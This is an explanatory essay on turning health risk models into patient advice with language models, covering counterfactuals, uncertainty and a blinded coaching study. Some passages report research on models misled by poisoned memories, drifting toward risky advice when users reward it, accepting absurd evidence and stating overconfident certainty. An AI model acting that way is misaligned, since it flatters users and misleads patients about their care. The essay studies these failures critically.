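Nine language models had to answer whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or whether this was uncertain. Without the trial reports, they chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments, such as ladders and mustard gas, than for the real ones. With the reports, they mostly answered as though the altered treatments were ordinary ones. None refused to answer. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the responses showed no sign that anything was wrong.

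Some models detected a problem but gave a reason to dismiss it. For example, one response to a trial of a SIM card suggested that the term might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Telling the models to be sceptical helped only a little. For every model, the average increase in "uncertain" answers over the original questions stayed below 13 percentage points. A larger model or one trained on medical text did no better. The researchers also had another language model flag implausible evidence and added the warning to the prompt. This made two smaller models somewhat better at detecting the problem, but their answers still tended to follow the evidence.

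These results suggest that models often fail to add a warning unprompted when summarising evidence, and the translation step is a similar task. A language model that is given the target "HDL cholesterol: 0.8" and told to explain it faithfully may explain how to lower the "good" cholesterol. The results don't show that the models would recommend mustard gas to a patient. The models were asked what the studies found, and "the outcome was higher" can be a correct answer even if the studies are absurd. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know how a model should respond in every such case.

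Letting the language model correct such targets can hide the risk model's errors. The Narrator that reversed the effect of family support was also correcting something that looked wrong. If it did the same with the pneumonia model, it might write that asthma raises the risk of death. That would be better for a patient to read, but it would hide the error from the people who need to find it. The advice would also no longer come from the risk model, although the patient would still see that model's score beside it.

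One option is to bar the language model from changing a target but allow it or another program to reject one. A rejected target goes to a clinician or developer with the original numbers intact, and the patient doesn't receive it. The experiment with warnings suggests that the rejection should not depend on the language model responding to a note in its prompt, so ordinary code should block the message.

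Such a check can find a contraindication only if it has the patient's diagnoses, medicines and symptoms, and it should treat a missing entry as unknown rather than normal.

### Old advice as new evidence

An agent that remembers earlier conversations can use its own mistakes as evidence. Suppose the invented patient starts walking more and, in the same week, starts taking a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Their resting heart rate drops to 70. If the patient mentions only the walking, the agent may store the note "walking lowered this patient's heart rate by ten beats". Months later, it retrieves the note, treats the invented cause as part of the patient's history, and recommends more walking because of it.

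Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested how language models behave with misleading memories. One part has 108 questions from seven areas, including health care, mental health and food safety. For each question, the researchers built a memory that mixed correct notes with misleading ones, such as a note that says a drug relieves headaches but omits its contraindications. The agent answered three related questions in a row, and the system stored each answer in that memory. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky answers and complained about cautious ones. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was safe or "misled", and answers that failed to warn about the risk counted as misled.

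The table gives the percentage of misled answers in the first and third rounds:

| Model | Answers stored | Answers stored, biased feedback | Biased feedback, with safety instructions and a correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85 → 90 | 86 → 94 | 66 → 82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77 → 77 | 77 → 83 | 22 → 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84 → 81 | 85 → 89 | 52 → 61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82 → 81 | 83 → 90 | 41 → 49 |

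Most of the harm was present in the first round, when the agent had only the misleading notes the researchers had written. Storing its own answers made little consistent difference. With biased feedback, the rate of harm rose four to eight percentage points over the three rounds. The correction tool, which lets the agent revise its memory, helped some models a great deal, but the rate still rose when the user rewarded risky advice.

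These percentages combine all seven areas, so they are not error rates for health advice. They also come from memories designed to mislead, and an ordinary patient's history would contain fewer misleading entries. But the biased user is realistic enough, since someone with a bad knee may well thank an agent for saying they can skip the physiotherapist and complain when it tells them to see one.

A health agent can avoid part of the problem by not treating its old advice as data. It can store measurements, diagnoses and medicines with their dates and sources, keep its past messages separately, and rerun the risk model and generator before giving new advice. Xie and colleagues did not test this arrangement. It would prevent the agent from using an old target as a current one, but the agent would still have to ask whether the patient had started any new medicines.

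## Uncertainty and how to tell a patient about it

If the clinic retrains the risk model, an agent that reruns it before each message may give a patient a different answer from last month's, even if nothing about the patient has changed. Retraining is only one source of uncertainty in a statement such as "Walk 3,000 more steps a day and your risk will fall from 59% to 48%."

| What is uncertain | Question for the invented patient | How to measure it |
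|---|---|---|
| The risk estimate | Is the risk really 59%? | Calibration, and the spread of estimates across equally good models |
| The counterfactual | Would another good model ask for the same change? | The share of retrained models for which the change still works |
| The effect of the intervention | How much would walking lower the risk? | A range from a trial or a causal model |
| The wording | Would the language model write the same advice again? | Repeated sampling from the same input |

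### One patient, many risk estimates

Calibration is the usual check on a risk estimate. A risk model is well calibrated if about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk get the disease, and likewise for other risk levels. In the invented town, the model gives everyone who walks little a 30% risk. That estimate is perfectly calibrated because 30% of them get heart disease, even though the risk is 60% for those with the lung illness and 10% for the rest.

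Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, argue that better data would not reveal one true risk for each person, because everyone belongs to countless groups and the risk depends on which group the model uses. They therefore measured how much a patient's estimate varies among models that a research team might have built.

Their data came from 1,122 patients who had surgery for an ovarian tumour in Leuven, Belgium. They set aside 100 patients for testing and used the rest to create a larger synthetic dataset for training. They then combined 33 modelling choices, six ways of defining measurements or filling gaps, and training data from three hospitals, which gave 594 combinations. For each combination, they trained one model on each of 100 random training samples, producing 59,400 models in total.

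When only the training sample varied, the central 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When the way the models were built also varied, the average span was still 39 points with 10,000 patients, and one patient's was 99. The models performed very well overall, on average ranking a patient with cancer above one without it more than nine times in ten. But at the 10% risk threshold often used for ovarian cancer, an average of 11% of the models put a given patient on the opposite side from the majority.

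Some of this spread comes from training on patients in Rome or Malmö and testing in Leuven. That is realistic, since many patients get predictions from a model built elsewhere. An ordinary confidence interval would have shown only the 4 points.

*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with far fewer models. The researchers fitted five kinds of model to data from 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using the same six inputs for each. The models were about equally good at ranking patients, but their risk estimates for one patient ranged from 3% to 37%. Poor calibration explains part of the disagreement, because one kind of model tended to overestimate risks and another to underestimate them. But even the three models with the best ranking scores gave another patient risks of 1.1%,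 1.2% and 2.8%, which fall on both sides of the 2% threshold for a possible clot.

A clinic can test its own model by retraining it many times. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose two measures for this. One is the width of the central 95% of a patient's estimates. The other is the flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained models that put the patient on different sides of the threshold:

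$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{2}{B(B-1)}\sum_{b<b'}\mathbf{1}\big[d^{(b)}\neq d^{(b')}\big]$$

Here $B$ is the number of retrained models and $d^{(b)}$ is the label from model $b$. If 80 of 100 models label the invented patient "high risk" and 20 don't, 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs of models have different labels, so the flip rate is 32%.

In Miller and Blume's simulations with 500 training records, people with a true risk of 40% to 50% got estimates that spanned 26 percentage points with logistic regression and 49 with a neural network, although both kinds of model classified about 73% of people correctly. With 5,000 records, the spans shrank to 8 and 15 points. When Miller and Blume kept the same 500 records and changed only the random numbers used to initialize and train the neural network, its estimates still spanned 14 points. Their abstract describes this variation as comparable to that from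 new training data, which is generous because new data produced a span of 49 points. Still, it is hard to justify letting any part of a patient's risk score depend on those random numbers.

On real heart-attack data, the neural networks' predictions varied most for patients far above the 7% treatment threshold, where the variation changed few decisions. A patient who follows a counterfactual usually ends up close to the threshold, because the generator tends to stop just past it, and there the same variation could more easily change the decision.

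### Changes that stop working

A patient's advice can depend on which of two equally accurate models the clinic installs. Suppose a second invented model is as accurate as the first but gives BMI a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.08, and steps a weight of 0.09 instead of 0.15. Like the first, it puts the patient's risk at 59%. The nearest change in the first model was about 2,530 more steps a day. With those extra steps, the second model still gives a risk of 54%, and its nearest change is a heart rate 7.6 beats per minute lower.

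*Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) distinguishes this problem from two related ones: the clinic may retrain its model before the patient finishes making the change, and the patient may not reach the target exactly.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often counterfactuals fail when the model changes. They trained small neural networks on four datasets, including the Pima diabetes records and a set of breast-tumour measurements. For each network they generated counterfactuals by several methods, then made 200 altered versions of the network. Some versions had resampled or extra training data, some had a different random start, and others had a different architecture or slightly altered parameters. These are some of the results for diabetes:

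| Method | How it tries to anticipate model changes | Still valid after the change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | It doesn't | 59% | 0.45 |
| APΔS | Tests small random changes to the network's parameters | 84% | 0.28 |
| BetaRCE | Tests a sample of retrained networks | 99% | 1.13 |
| RobX, strict setting | Moves towards a real record with a stable prediction | 100% | 2.32 |

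The altered networks were similar to the originals. Even resampling the training data, which had the largest effect, changed only about 5% of predictions on the test records. The plain counterfactuals failed so often because they lay close to the decision boundary.

A method's guarantee can also cover much less than it seems to. On the breast-tumour data, APΔS counterfactuals stayed valid under 94% of small parameter changes but only 11% of retrainings from a new random start. Across seven methods that Ahmed and colleagues tested on credit data, between 34% and 100% of counterfactuals stayed valid when the neural network was replaced with one trained on a different version of the data.

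The most durable counterfactuals usually require larger changes. RobX's strict setting required changes about five times as large as the plain method's. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user set a minimum average probability of the wanted result across a group of models, and a higher minimum pushes the counterfactual farther from the decision boundary. The extra distance means more effort for a loan applicant, but for a patient it could also mean a higher dose or a longer walk on a bad knee, so a clinician should limit the size of the changes before the program searches for a counterfactual on which the models agree.

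Agreement among models is no evidence about health, since every model trained on the invented town's records would recommend walking.

### A range for the benefit

A program can produce a range for the effect of an intervention by drawing many plausible versions of a causal model's equations, calculating the effect in each, and reporting the central 95% of the results. The safety margin that Karimi and colleagues add to recourse is based on this calculation. Suppose again that each 1,000 extra steps lower the invented patient's heart rate by one beat, with a standard deviation of half a beat. Then 3,000 more steps lower it by between 0 and 6 beats, and the risk model's output falls to between 41% and 48%.

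Now suppose researchers randomly assign 4,000 people like this patient either to coaching that adds about 3,000 steps a day or to usual care. After ten years, 1,180 of the 2,000 people in usual care have the disease (59%), compared with 1,120 of the 2,000 walkers (56%). The difference and its 95% confidence interval are

$$0.59-0.56\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.59\times0.41}{2000}+\frac{0.56\times0.44}{2000}}=0.03\pm0.031$$

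or about 0 to 6 fewer cases per 100 people. The walkers' risk is therefore between about 53% and 59%, and this range does not even overlap with the one from the causal model. The causal model varied the effect of walking on heart rate but took for granted that the other weights in the risk formula were causal. A range covers only the assumptions that somebody varied, so a narrow one can be a sign of confidence or of a short list. Clinicians also thought some of the gains in Google's 12-week coaching projections too optimistic.

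If coaching harmed nobody, about 97 of every 100 walkers would have had the same outcome without it. This is normal for prevention, but few patients would guess it from being told "your risk will fall".

### The same prompt, twenty times

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same counterfactual can lead to different advice. In *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, Lee (2026) wrote six patient descriptions and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate an exercise plan for each one 20 times. The wording was very similar across repetitions, with average similarity scores of 0.88 to 0.94 out of 1, but the exercise intensity was less stable. For a healthy 30-year-old man, strength training was moderate in 14 plans and hard in 6. For a 68-year-old woman with high blood pressure, diabetes and obesity, it was light in 15 plans, and a second language model could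 not classify its intensity in the other 5.

All 120 plans contained contraindications, precautions, symptoms to watch for and warnings. The plans for the 68-year-old averaged 61 safety sentences, so she might well miss the one about dizziness, which was one of her symptoms.

Lowering a model's randomness setting doesn't eliminate variation in its answers. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports substantial variation even at a low setting. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested 14 commercial deployments by repeating the same prompts. None gave identical output every time, and 12 changed at least one of their assessments.

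Physicians' ratings vary too, and in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) they varied more than language models' ratings. For one patient in a short visit, the median standard deviation was 1.39 for physicians and 0.55 for the models. But a model that gives everyone the same bad advice also has no variation, so stability is useful only for advice that has passed other checks.

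The simplest test for a health agent is to generate the message 20 times from one counterfactual and extract the action, the amount and the warnings from each version. If 17 messages suggest walking and 3 suggest asking about a heart drug, the language model is choosing between medical recommendations at random. Limiting the actions to a fixed list and using ordinary code to insert the numbers would remove most of this variation, while the language model could still vary the wording.

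### Confidence scores and their readers

A developer could also prompt the language model to rate its confidence, but this rating is a poor substitute for any of these measurements. The rating concerns whether the model's own statement is correct, and it tends to be too high. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* found that Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy on medical questions but fifth in calibration, because of overconfidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* used 2,487 questions in the style of American medical exams and found that the probabilities a model assigns to its output words were better calibrated than the confidence it states. The difference was small for GPT-4o, the best model tested.

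*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that language models presented 88% of the most serious errors with high confidence when explaining radiology results to patients. The rate was 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100% for Grok. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

Even a sensible uncertainty score helps only if it changes what people do. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American adults eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. All the participants had degrees, and none worked in medicine. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

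| Display | Agreed with the AI | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 67% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | 65% |

Shading made people agree with the AI more often, and none of the uncertainty displays improved their accuracy. Scores for each step discouraged checking, with people clicking on the supplied links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty. The detailed diagram of uncertainty may have given people the impression that someone had already checked the answer.

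The scores were often overconfident, and Villavicencio and colleagues left them uncorrected because overconfidence is typical of current methods. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how people would respond to accurate scores. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty did improve accuracy.

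In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, though only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts agreed with a program's wrong labels for blood cells in 12 of 30 responses, even when shown uncertainty scores. The experiment had no comparison without scores, and some of the wrong labels came with low uncertainty, so the scores may still have helped.

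### Words, frequencies and ranges

Words such as "common" and "rare" are a bad way to express a probability. Package leaflets in the European Union use "common" for side effects that affect 1% to 10% of people. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Those who read "common" put the chance of a side effect at 34% on average, compared with 8% for those who saw the number. For "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%. If an agent writes "walking may cause knee pain in rare cases", the word "rare" could scare off people it was supposed to reassure.

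Natural frequencies, such as "6 out of 100 people like you", avoid this and also show which group the number describes. *Beyond Fracture Probability* describes them as consistently easier to understand than percentages, although the experiments in the leaflet review found an advantage only for some readers. A picture of 100 people with some coloured in can also help. In the online survey reported in *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, participants liked this format best and read it correctly most often.

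A frequency also needs a time period, because "59 out of 100" means something very different over one year than over a lifetime. Professionals often leave the period out. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 leaflets and websites that help patients choose between treatments, and only 68 gave one.

Relative risks are also worth avoiding. "Walking cuts your risk by 5%" and "3 fewer people in 100" describe the same result from an invented trial, but a reader could easily take 5% to mean five people in 100.

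Ranges are harder to explain. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, randomly assigned adults in the United States and Norway to different summaries of a trial on wearing glasses to prevent Covid, and analysed 995 responses. When a summary plainly stated how sure researchers were, the share of adults who correctly understood the uncertain benefit rose from 21% to 37% in the United States and from 42% to 53% in Norway. The standard phrases that guideline writers use to grade evidence helped less consistently.

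Adding a margin of error raised the share of people who understood how precise the result was from at most 4% to between 21% and 36%, depending on the version. The low score without the margin is unsurprising, since those people could only guess. It is more useful to know that about two-thirds or more of the people who saw the margin still chose the wrong interpretation.

### One recommendation, written three ways

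Here is the walking advice for the invented patient in three forms. The last one uses the invented trial.

| Form | Message |
|---|---|
| Bare instruction | Walk 3,000 more steps a day to lower your resting heart rate and your risk. |
| Vague disclaimer | Walking 3,000 more steps a day may lower your resting heart rate and your risk. AI can make mistakes. Please consult a healthcare professional. |
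| Specific statement | Try to build up to 3,000 more steps a day over a few weeks. Out of 100 people like you, about 59 get this disease within ten years. With coaching to walk more, about 56 do, which is 3 fewer. The real difference could be anywhere from 0 to 6. These numbers come from one trial of 4,000 people, not from your personal risk score. Talk to a doctor or nurse first if you take heart medicine, get dizzy or have trouble walking, and also if your resting heart rate keeps rising. Stop and get urgent help for chest pain or fainting. |

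The bare instruction is the easiest to remember and probably the most persuasive. Two trials that Holst and colleagues cite suggest that it persuades because people tend to assume evidence is good unless told otherwise. This is an advantage if the evidence is good.

Some evidence supports disclaimers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers about a language model's limitations reduced excessive trust. In another, the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. But a disclaimer under every message can't help a patient tell well-supported advice from a guess, and a patient told only to "consult a professional" doesn't learn what to ask about.

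The evidence on frequencies and plain statements of certainty favours the parts of the specific version, but none of these experiments tested such a message as a whole. The specific version is also about seven times as long as the bare instruction. An app could show the action and the urgent warning first, with the numbers directly below. I would leave out the disagreement between retrained models, which belongs in a report to the clinic. If the models disagree badly about whether the patient is at high risk, the agent should not send personalised advice.

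### Does admitting doubt put people off?

Some developers will object that a patient who reads "anywhere from 0 to 6" will stay inactive. Trials cited by Holst and colleagues support this objection. Telling people that the evidence for a measure was of low quality reduced their trust, their belief that the measure worked and their likelihood of adopting it.

When the evidence is weak, lower adherence is partly appropriate. A patient with painful knees could reasonably decide that 3 fewer cases in 100, and perhaps none, are not worth an hour of discomfort every day. Adherence is good only if the advice is good, so a patient would do well to ignore a target that lowers their "good" cholesterol.

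An agent can be firm and still honest when advice is well supported. It has no reason to hedge about whether smoking causes heart disease, and hedging would mislead the patient as much as overconfidence about walking would. If the agent attaches the same doubt to everything, a patient may treat a proven blood-pressure drug as no more important than a step target.

How much a number's format affects behaviour is also uncertain. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed experiments on presenting health probabilities and found far stronger evidence for effects on perceptions than on behaviour or intentions. This weakens confident claims that ranges reduce adherence, as well as any claim that they improve it.

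A change in a patient's risk estimate doesn't have to destroy their trust. *How do women experience a change in their clinically-derived breast cancer risk* describes women in a British clinic who learned that their estimated risk had changed. They welcomed the update and trusted the new figure, possibly because they already trusted the clinic. A new health app has no such history with its users. If it tells the invented patient that 3,000 more steps will change their label to "low risk", and a retrained model still labels them "high risk" after months of walking, the patient has a good reason to ignore the app's next piece of advice.

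## Blinded expert review of counterfactual health coaching

Experts can check advice for mistakes before any patient sees it. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues at Google Research reported a blinded review in which five health coaches and five clinicians compared pairs of 12-week lifestyle plans. A language model wrote both plans in each pair, one with and one without counterfactual projections of the person's health. The coaches preferred the plan written with projections 71.4% of the time, and the clinicians judged nearly all the plans to be within safe exercise limits.

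### A health age built from hazard ratios

The system expresses every projection as a "health age", which is a person's real age with years added or subtracted for four Fitbit measurements: daily steps, nightly sleep, resting heart rate and weekly active minutes. Active minutes are minutes of at least moderate exercise, and vigorous minutes count double.

Each measurement has a hazard ratio taken from published research. A hazard ratio compares how fast people with a given value develop a disease, or die, with the rate among people at a reference value. The formula is

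$$\Delta\text{Age}=\frac{1}{0.1}\sum_i w_i\ln(\text{HR}_i)$$

where $\text{HR}_i$ is the hazard ratio for measurement $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight.

| Measurement | Adds nothing | Hazard ratio at other values | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 a day | Multiplied by 0.88 for each extra 1,000, up to 9,000 steps, and divided by 0.88 for each 1,000 fewer | 0.477 |
| Active minutes | Under 115 a week | 0.76 at 245, 0.71 at 418, 0.68 from 500 | 0.695 |
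| Resting heart rate | 60 or lower | 1.08 at 70, 1.33 at 90 | 0.707 |
| Sleep | 6 to 9 hours | 1.20 for each hour too few, 1.34 for each hour too many | 0.879 |

The weights stop the formula from counting the same thing twice, since people who walk more also tend to have more active minutes and a lower heart rate. Each measurement's weight, plus every other measurement's weight multiplied by the correlation between the two, must add up to 1. If only two measurements were correlated, with a correlation of 0.5, each of them would get a weight of 0.67.

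The example person walks 5,000 steps a day, gets 60 active minutes a week, has a resting heart rate of 76 and sleeps 5.5 hours. They are 3,000 steps below the reference, so the log hazard ratio is 3 × 0.128 = 0.383. Multiplying by 0.477 and dividing by 0.1 gives 1.83 years. The table shows the full score before and after a change in habits.

| | Before | Years | After | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
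| Steps a day | 5,000 | +1.83 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Active minutes a week | 60 | 0 | 150 | −0.51 |
| Resting heart rate | 76 | +0.99 | 72 | +0.69 |
| Hours of sleep | 5.5 | +0.80 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Total | | **+3.6** | | **+0.2** |

The person's health age has dropped by about 3.4 years. The same inputs always give the same result, which is an advantage over asking a language model. When Lee and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate health ages from the same measurements, its repeated answers for the same person had an average standard deviation of 2.7 years, even at the lowest randomness setting tested.

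### What a "year" means

The formula doesn't predict how long anyone will live, though someone who reads that they have become 3.4 years younger may expect to live 3.4 years longer. The formula divides by 0.1 because the risk of death rises by roughly 10% with each year of adult age. A drop of 3.4 years therefore means the combined hazard in the formula has fallen by 29%.

The combined hazard is a reasonable index of healthy habits, but it is not the risk of any particular disease, because it adds together figures for different outcomes. The step figures come from a study of diabetes, and the sleep figures from a study of heart attacks. The paper attributes the heart-rate figures to heart failure but cites a meta-analysis whose title refers to deaths.

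Lee and colleagues checked the score against the records of Fitbit users in All of Us, a large American health study. Among 14,663 people free of high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease at the start, each extra health-age year was associated with a 2% higher rate of developing one of them, after adjustment for age, sex and BMI. The increase was 4% in a second analysis, which used the score from the previous three months. In the same analyses, each calendar year of age was associated with a 2% to 3% higher rate, so a health-age year predicts about the same increase as a calendar year. But at 2% to 4% per year, a health age 3.4 years lower corresponds to a rate only 7% to 13% lower, much less than the 29% in the formula.

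Adding the health age to age, sex and BMI only raised how often pairs of people were put in the right order of risk from 64.9% to 65.4%. The check was also a weak test of the score's heart-rate term. All of Us supplied each day's minimum heart rate instead of a true resting rate, and the average was 55. Rates up to 60 add nothing to the score, so the term was zero for most participants.

In a different group, the score correlated more strongly with a standard rating of heart health (0.51) than a blood-based measure of ageing did (0.41). Some of the score's correlation arose because two of the rating's seven parts, sleep and activity, came from the same wearable data as the score.

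### Projecting 12 weeks ahead

To compare possible plans, the system has to estimate how a person's body will respond. Its sensor model learned from weekly data on 96,957 Fitbit users. The model treats steps, sleep and minutes of cardio exercise as actions, and measurements such as heart rate and breathing rate as the state of the body. It compresses each week's state into a list of 128 numbers. If $d_t$ is the change in that list from the previous week to week $t$, the model predicts the next change as

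$$d_{t+1}=M_t\,d_t$$

The matrix $M_t$ depends on the current state and the week's actions, and it can enlarge, shrink or redirect the most recent change. Adding up the predicted changes week by week gives the projection, which a simple decoder turns back into heart rate and the other measurements.

Under the equation, if a person's state were identical in the two starting weeks, the first change would be zero, and the model would project an unchanged heart rate however much the person planned to walk. Real measurements always differ a little from week to week, and each projection is based on that difference, even though some of it is due to chance, a cold or a bad night.

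For new people, the model's forecasts explained 88% of the variation in resting heart rate, compared with 70% for assuming that the last value would stay the same. But the model received people's actual later steps, sleep and exercise. The test therefore shows that the model can forecast heart rate from habits people chose for themselves, but not that it can predict what would happen if they changed those habits on its advice.

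The sensor model also contributes less to the projected benefit than its size suggests. The plan sets the targets for steps and sleep, and the model projects only heart rate and active minutes. In the worked example, 2.6 of the 3.4 years come from applying the published hazard ratios to the plan's step and sleep targets.

### Weighing benefit against effort

The search tries many combinations of steps, sleep and cardio exercise. It compares each combination $c$ with continuing as before and calculates

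$$E(c)=\sum_k\left(\frac{c_k-b_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2,\qquad \text{score}(c)=\frac{\text{years gained}}{1+E(c)}$$

Here $b_k$ is the person's current level of behaviour $k$, $c_k$ is the proposed level, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that behaviour in the person's past data. The system discards options that gain 0.1 years or less and passes up to three of the best to the language model: one focused on sleep, one on movement and one on both.

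Suppose the person in the example has a step count that typically varies by 1,500. Considering only the direct effect of steps, the scores are:

| Extra steps a day | Years gained | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1,500 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 3,000 | 1.83 | 4 | 0.37 |

When the gain rises in a straight line, the best target equals the person's own standard deviation, which means asking people to add about as much as their habits already vary. That is sensible for someone who walks more in some weeks because they feel like it. But if someone's steps vary because of arthritis flare-ups, the bad weeks raise the target even though they don't show that the person can choose to walk more.

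The paper describes safety constraints on the search, but its specific limits apply to behaviour. It caps sleep targets at nine hours and sets no general maximum for step targets, although the language model's instructions describe all options as within the person's own peaks from the past 24 weeks. A peak from before an injury or a new diagnosis is a poor guide to what is safe now.

Missing data also need a limit. Before an automated comparison of the plans, Lee and colleagues excluded 155 people whose missing sleep data appeared as zero hours in the final week. The formula would add 9.6 years for a night of zero hours.

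### What the language model knew

Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote both plans for each person. It received the person's age, sex, BMI and up to 24 weeks of wearable data. Each plan had to be 500 to 700 words long, with a warm tone and three four-week phases. For the counterfactual plan, the model also received the person's health age, a projection assuming unchanged habits and the options from the search. Lee and colleagues matched the tone and length because the plans without projections were dry lists in early trials.

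The prompts, which the supplement prints in full, do not include medicines or diagnoses. The same research project had collected this information from 1,654 people, of whom 33% took cardiovascular medication and 9% took diabetes medication. If the 49 people whose plans the experts reviewed were similar, about 16 of them were taking a heart or blood-pressure drug that the prompts left out. Medication affects both the score and the safety of the advice. A beta-blocker that lowers someone's heart rate from 80 to 70 makes them score 0.7 years "younger" with no change in habits, and extra exercise can cause dangerously low glucose in someone who injects insulin.

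Both prompts include instructions to suggest gentler activities, such as swimming, where appropriate, but neither includes instructions to warn about chest pain or dizziness or to advise on when to see a doctor.

The counterfactual prompt also makes the projections look more certain than they are. The language model must give the "exact" gain in health age for each option and must not use the words "simulation" and "model". It must describe one future as where the current routine leads and the other as personalised pathways forward. The prompt includes no range for any projection, so a reader would have little reason to suspect that "2.3 years younger" is an uncertain estimate.

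### What the coaches and clinicians decided

The researchers drew ten people from each of five groups, such as inactive people who slept too little and active people who slept well. They dropped one case because its two plans were identical, which left 49. Each of the ten experts rated both plans in every case, which gave 245 paired ratings from the coaches and 245 from the clinicians. Only the coaches chose an overall winner.

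| | Counterfactual plans | Comparison plans |
|---|---|---|
| Coaches: better plan overall | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| Coaches: more likely to be followed long term | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| Coaches: realistic and not overwhelming | 98.8% | 82.9% |
| Coaches: easy to understand | 84.9% | 89.8% |
| Coaches: contrasts change with carrying on as before | 73.5% | 5.7% |
| Clinicians: within safe exercise limits | 99.2% | 97.6% |
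| Clinicians: claims about the body are correct | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Clinicians: biologically plausible within 12 weeks | 86.1% | 81.6% |

#### Five coaches, two opinions

On average, the coaches chose the counterfactual plan in 71.4% of cases, but they differed widely. Two chose it in 90% and 98% of cases, while the other three chose it in 53%, 57% and 59%, close to the 50% expected by chance. One of those three thought people would be more likely to follow the comparison plan. The paper's confidence interval of 65.5% to 76.7% treats all 245 choices as independent, which overstates the certainty of a result from only five coaches.

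The paper also reports that a majority of the coaches preferred the counterfactual plan in 43 of the 49 cases. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the two enthusiastic coaches nearly always supplied two of the three votes needed. If each coach had chosen the counterfactual plan at random at their own overall rate, the expected number of majorities would also have been 43, so the majority count adds almost nothing to the coaches' individual rates.

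It is also unclear why the coaches preferred these plans. The paper describes the two conditions as differing only in access to the projections, but the prompts differ in other ways. The counterfactual prompt includes instructions to offer two or three options and to contrast two futures. The comparison prompt includes neither instruction, so its score of 5.7% on that contrast is unsurprising. In their comments, several coaches praised having a choice of options. Mentions of health age in the plans probably also let the experts tell the two kinds apart after a few cases, despite the blinding.

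A third set of plans with the same layout but scrambled projections would help separate these explanations. If the coaches liked those plans equally well, their preference would be due to the format rather than the sensor model.

#### Safe for whom?

The clinicians were asked whether each plan stayed within safe limits for exercise intensity. They answered "no" twice for the counterfactual plans and six times for the comparison plans. With so few negative answers, the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.289). The results suggest that the projections did not make the plans noticeably less safe in the clinicians' opinion.

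The paper describes the information shown to the experts as a snapshot of recent measurements and does not mention a medical history. A clinician who doesn't know that a patient has angina can judge only whether a plan would be safe for a typical person of that age, weight and activity level. The people in the 49 cases were also mostly middle-aged, with an average age of 49.5. The review provides little evidence about frail patients or those with several illnesses, who are the most likely to be harmed by a change in exercise.

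Forty-nine cases are also too few to rule out a rare danger. Even if every counterfactual plan reviewed had been safe, the true share of unsafe plans could plausibly have been as high as 6%.

The clinicians disagreed much more about plausibility. One accepted every plan of both kinds, while another accepted 43% of the counterfactual plans and 20% of the comparison plans. The average of 86.1% therefore depends heavily on which clinicians the researchers recruited.

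Nobody followed any of the plans, so the 71% for long-term adherence reflects coaches' guesses about which plan people would stick to. Experienced coaches may be good at such guesses, but the study did not test this.

The experts' written comments are in some ways more useful than their scores. One of the most enthusiastic coaches noticed that "+1,000 steps per day" could be read as raising the daily target by another 1,000 steps every day. Someone who read it that way would be trying to walk 84,000 extra steps a day by the end of week 12. The language model had copied the number correctly, so checking it against the search's output would not have caught the problem.

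### Extra steps for people who need sleep

The counterfactual plans did worst for people who walked at least 10,000 steps a day but slept less than seven hours. The coaches preferred them in only 60% of these comparisons, which is compatible with no preference. Some plans called for even more walking from people who already walked 10,000 to 14,000 steps a day, when the obvious advice was to sleep longer.

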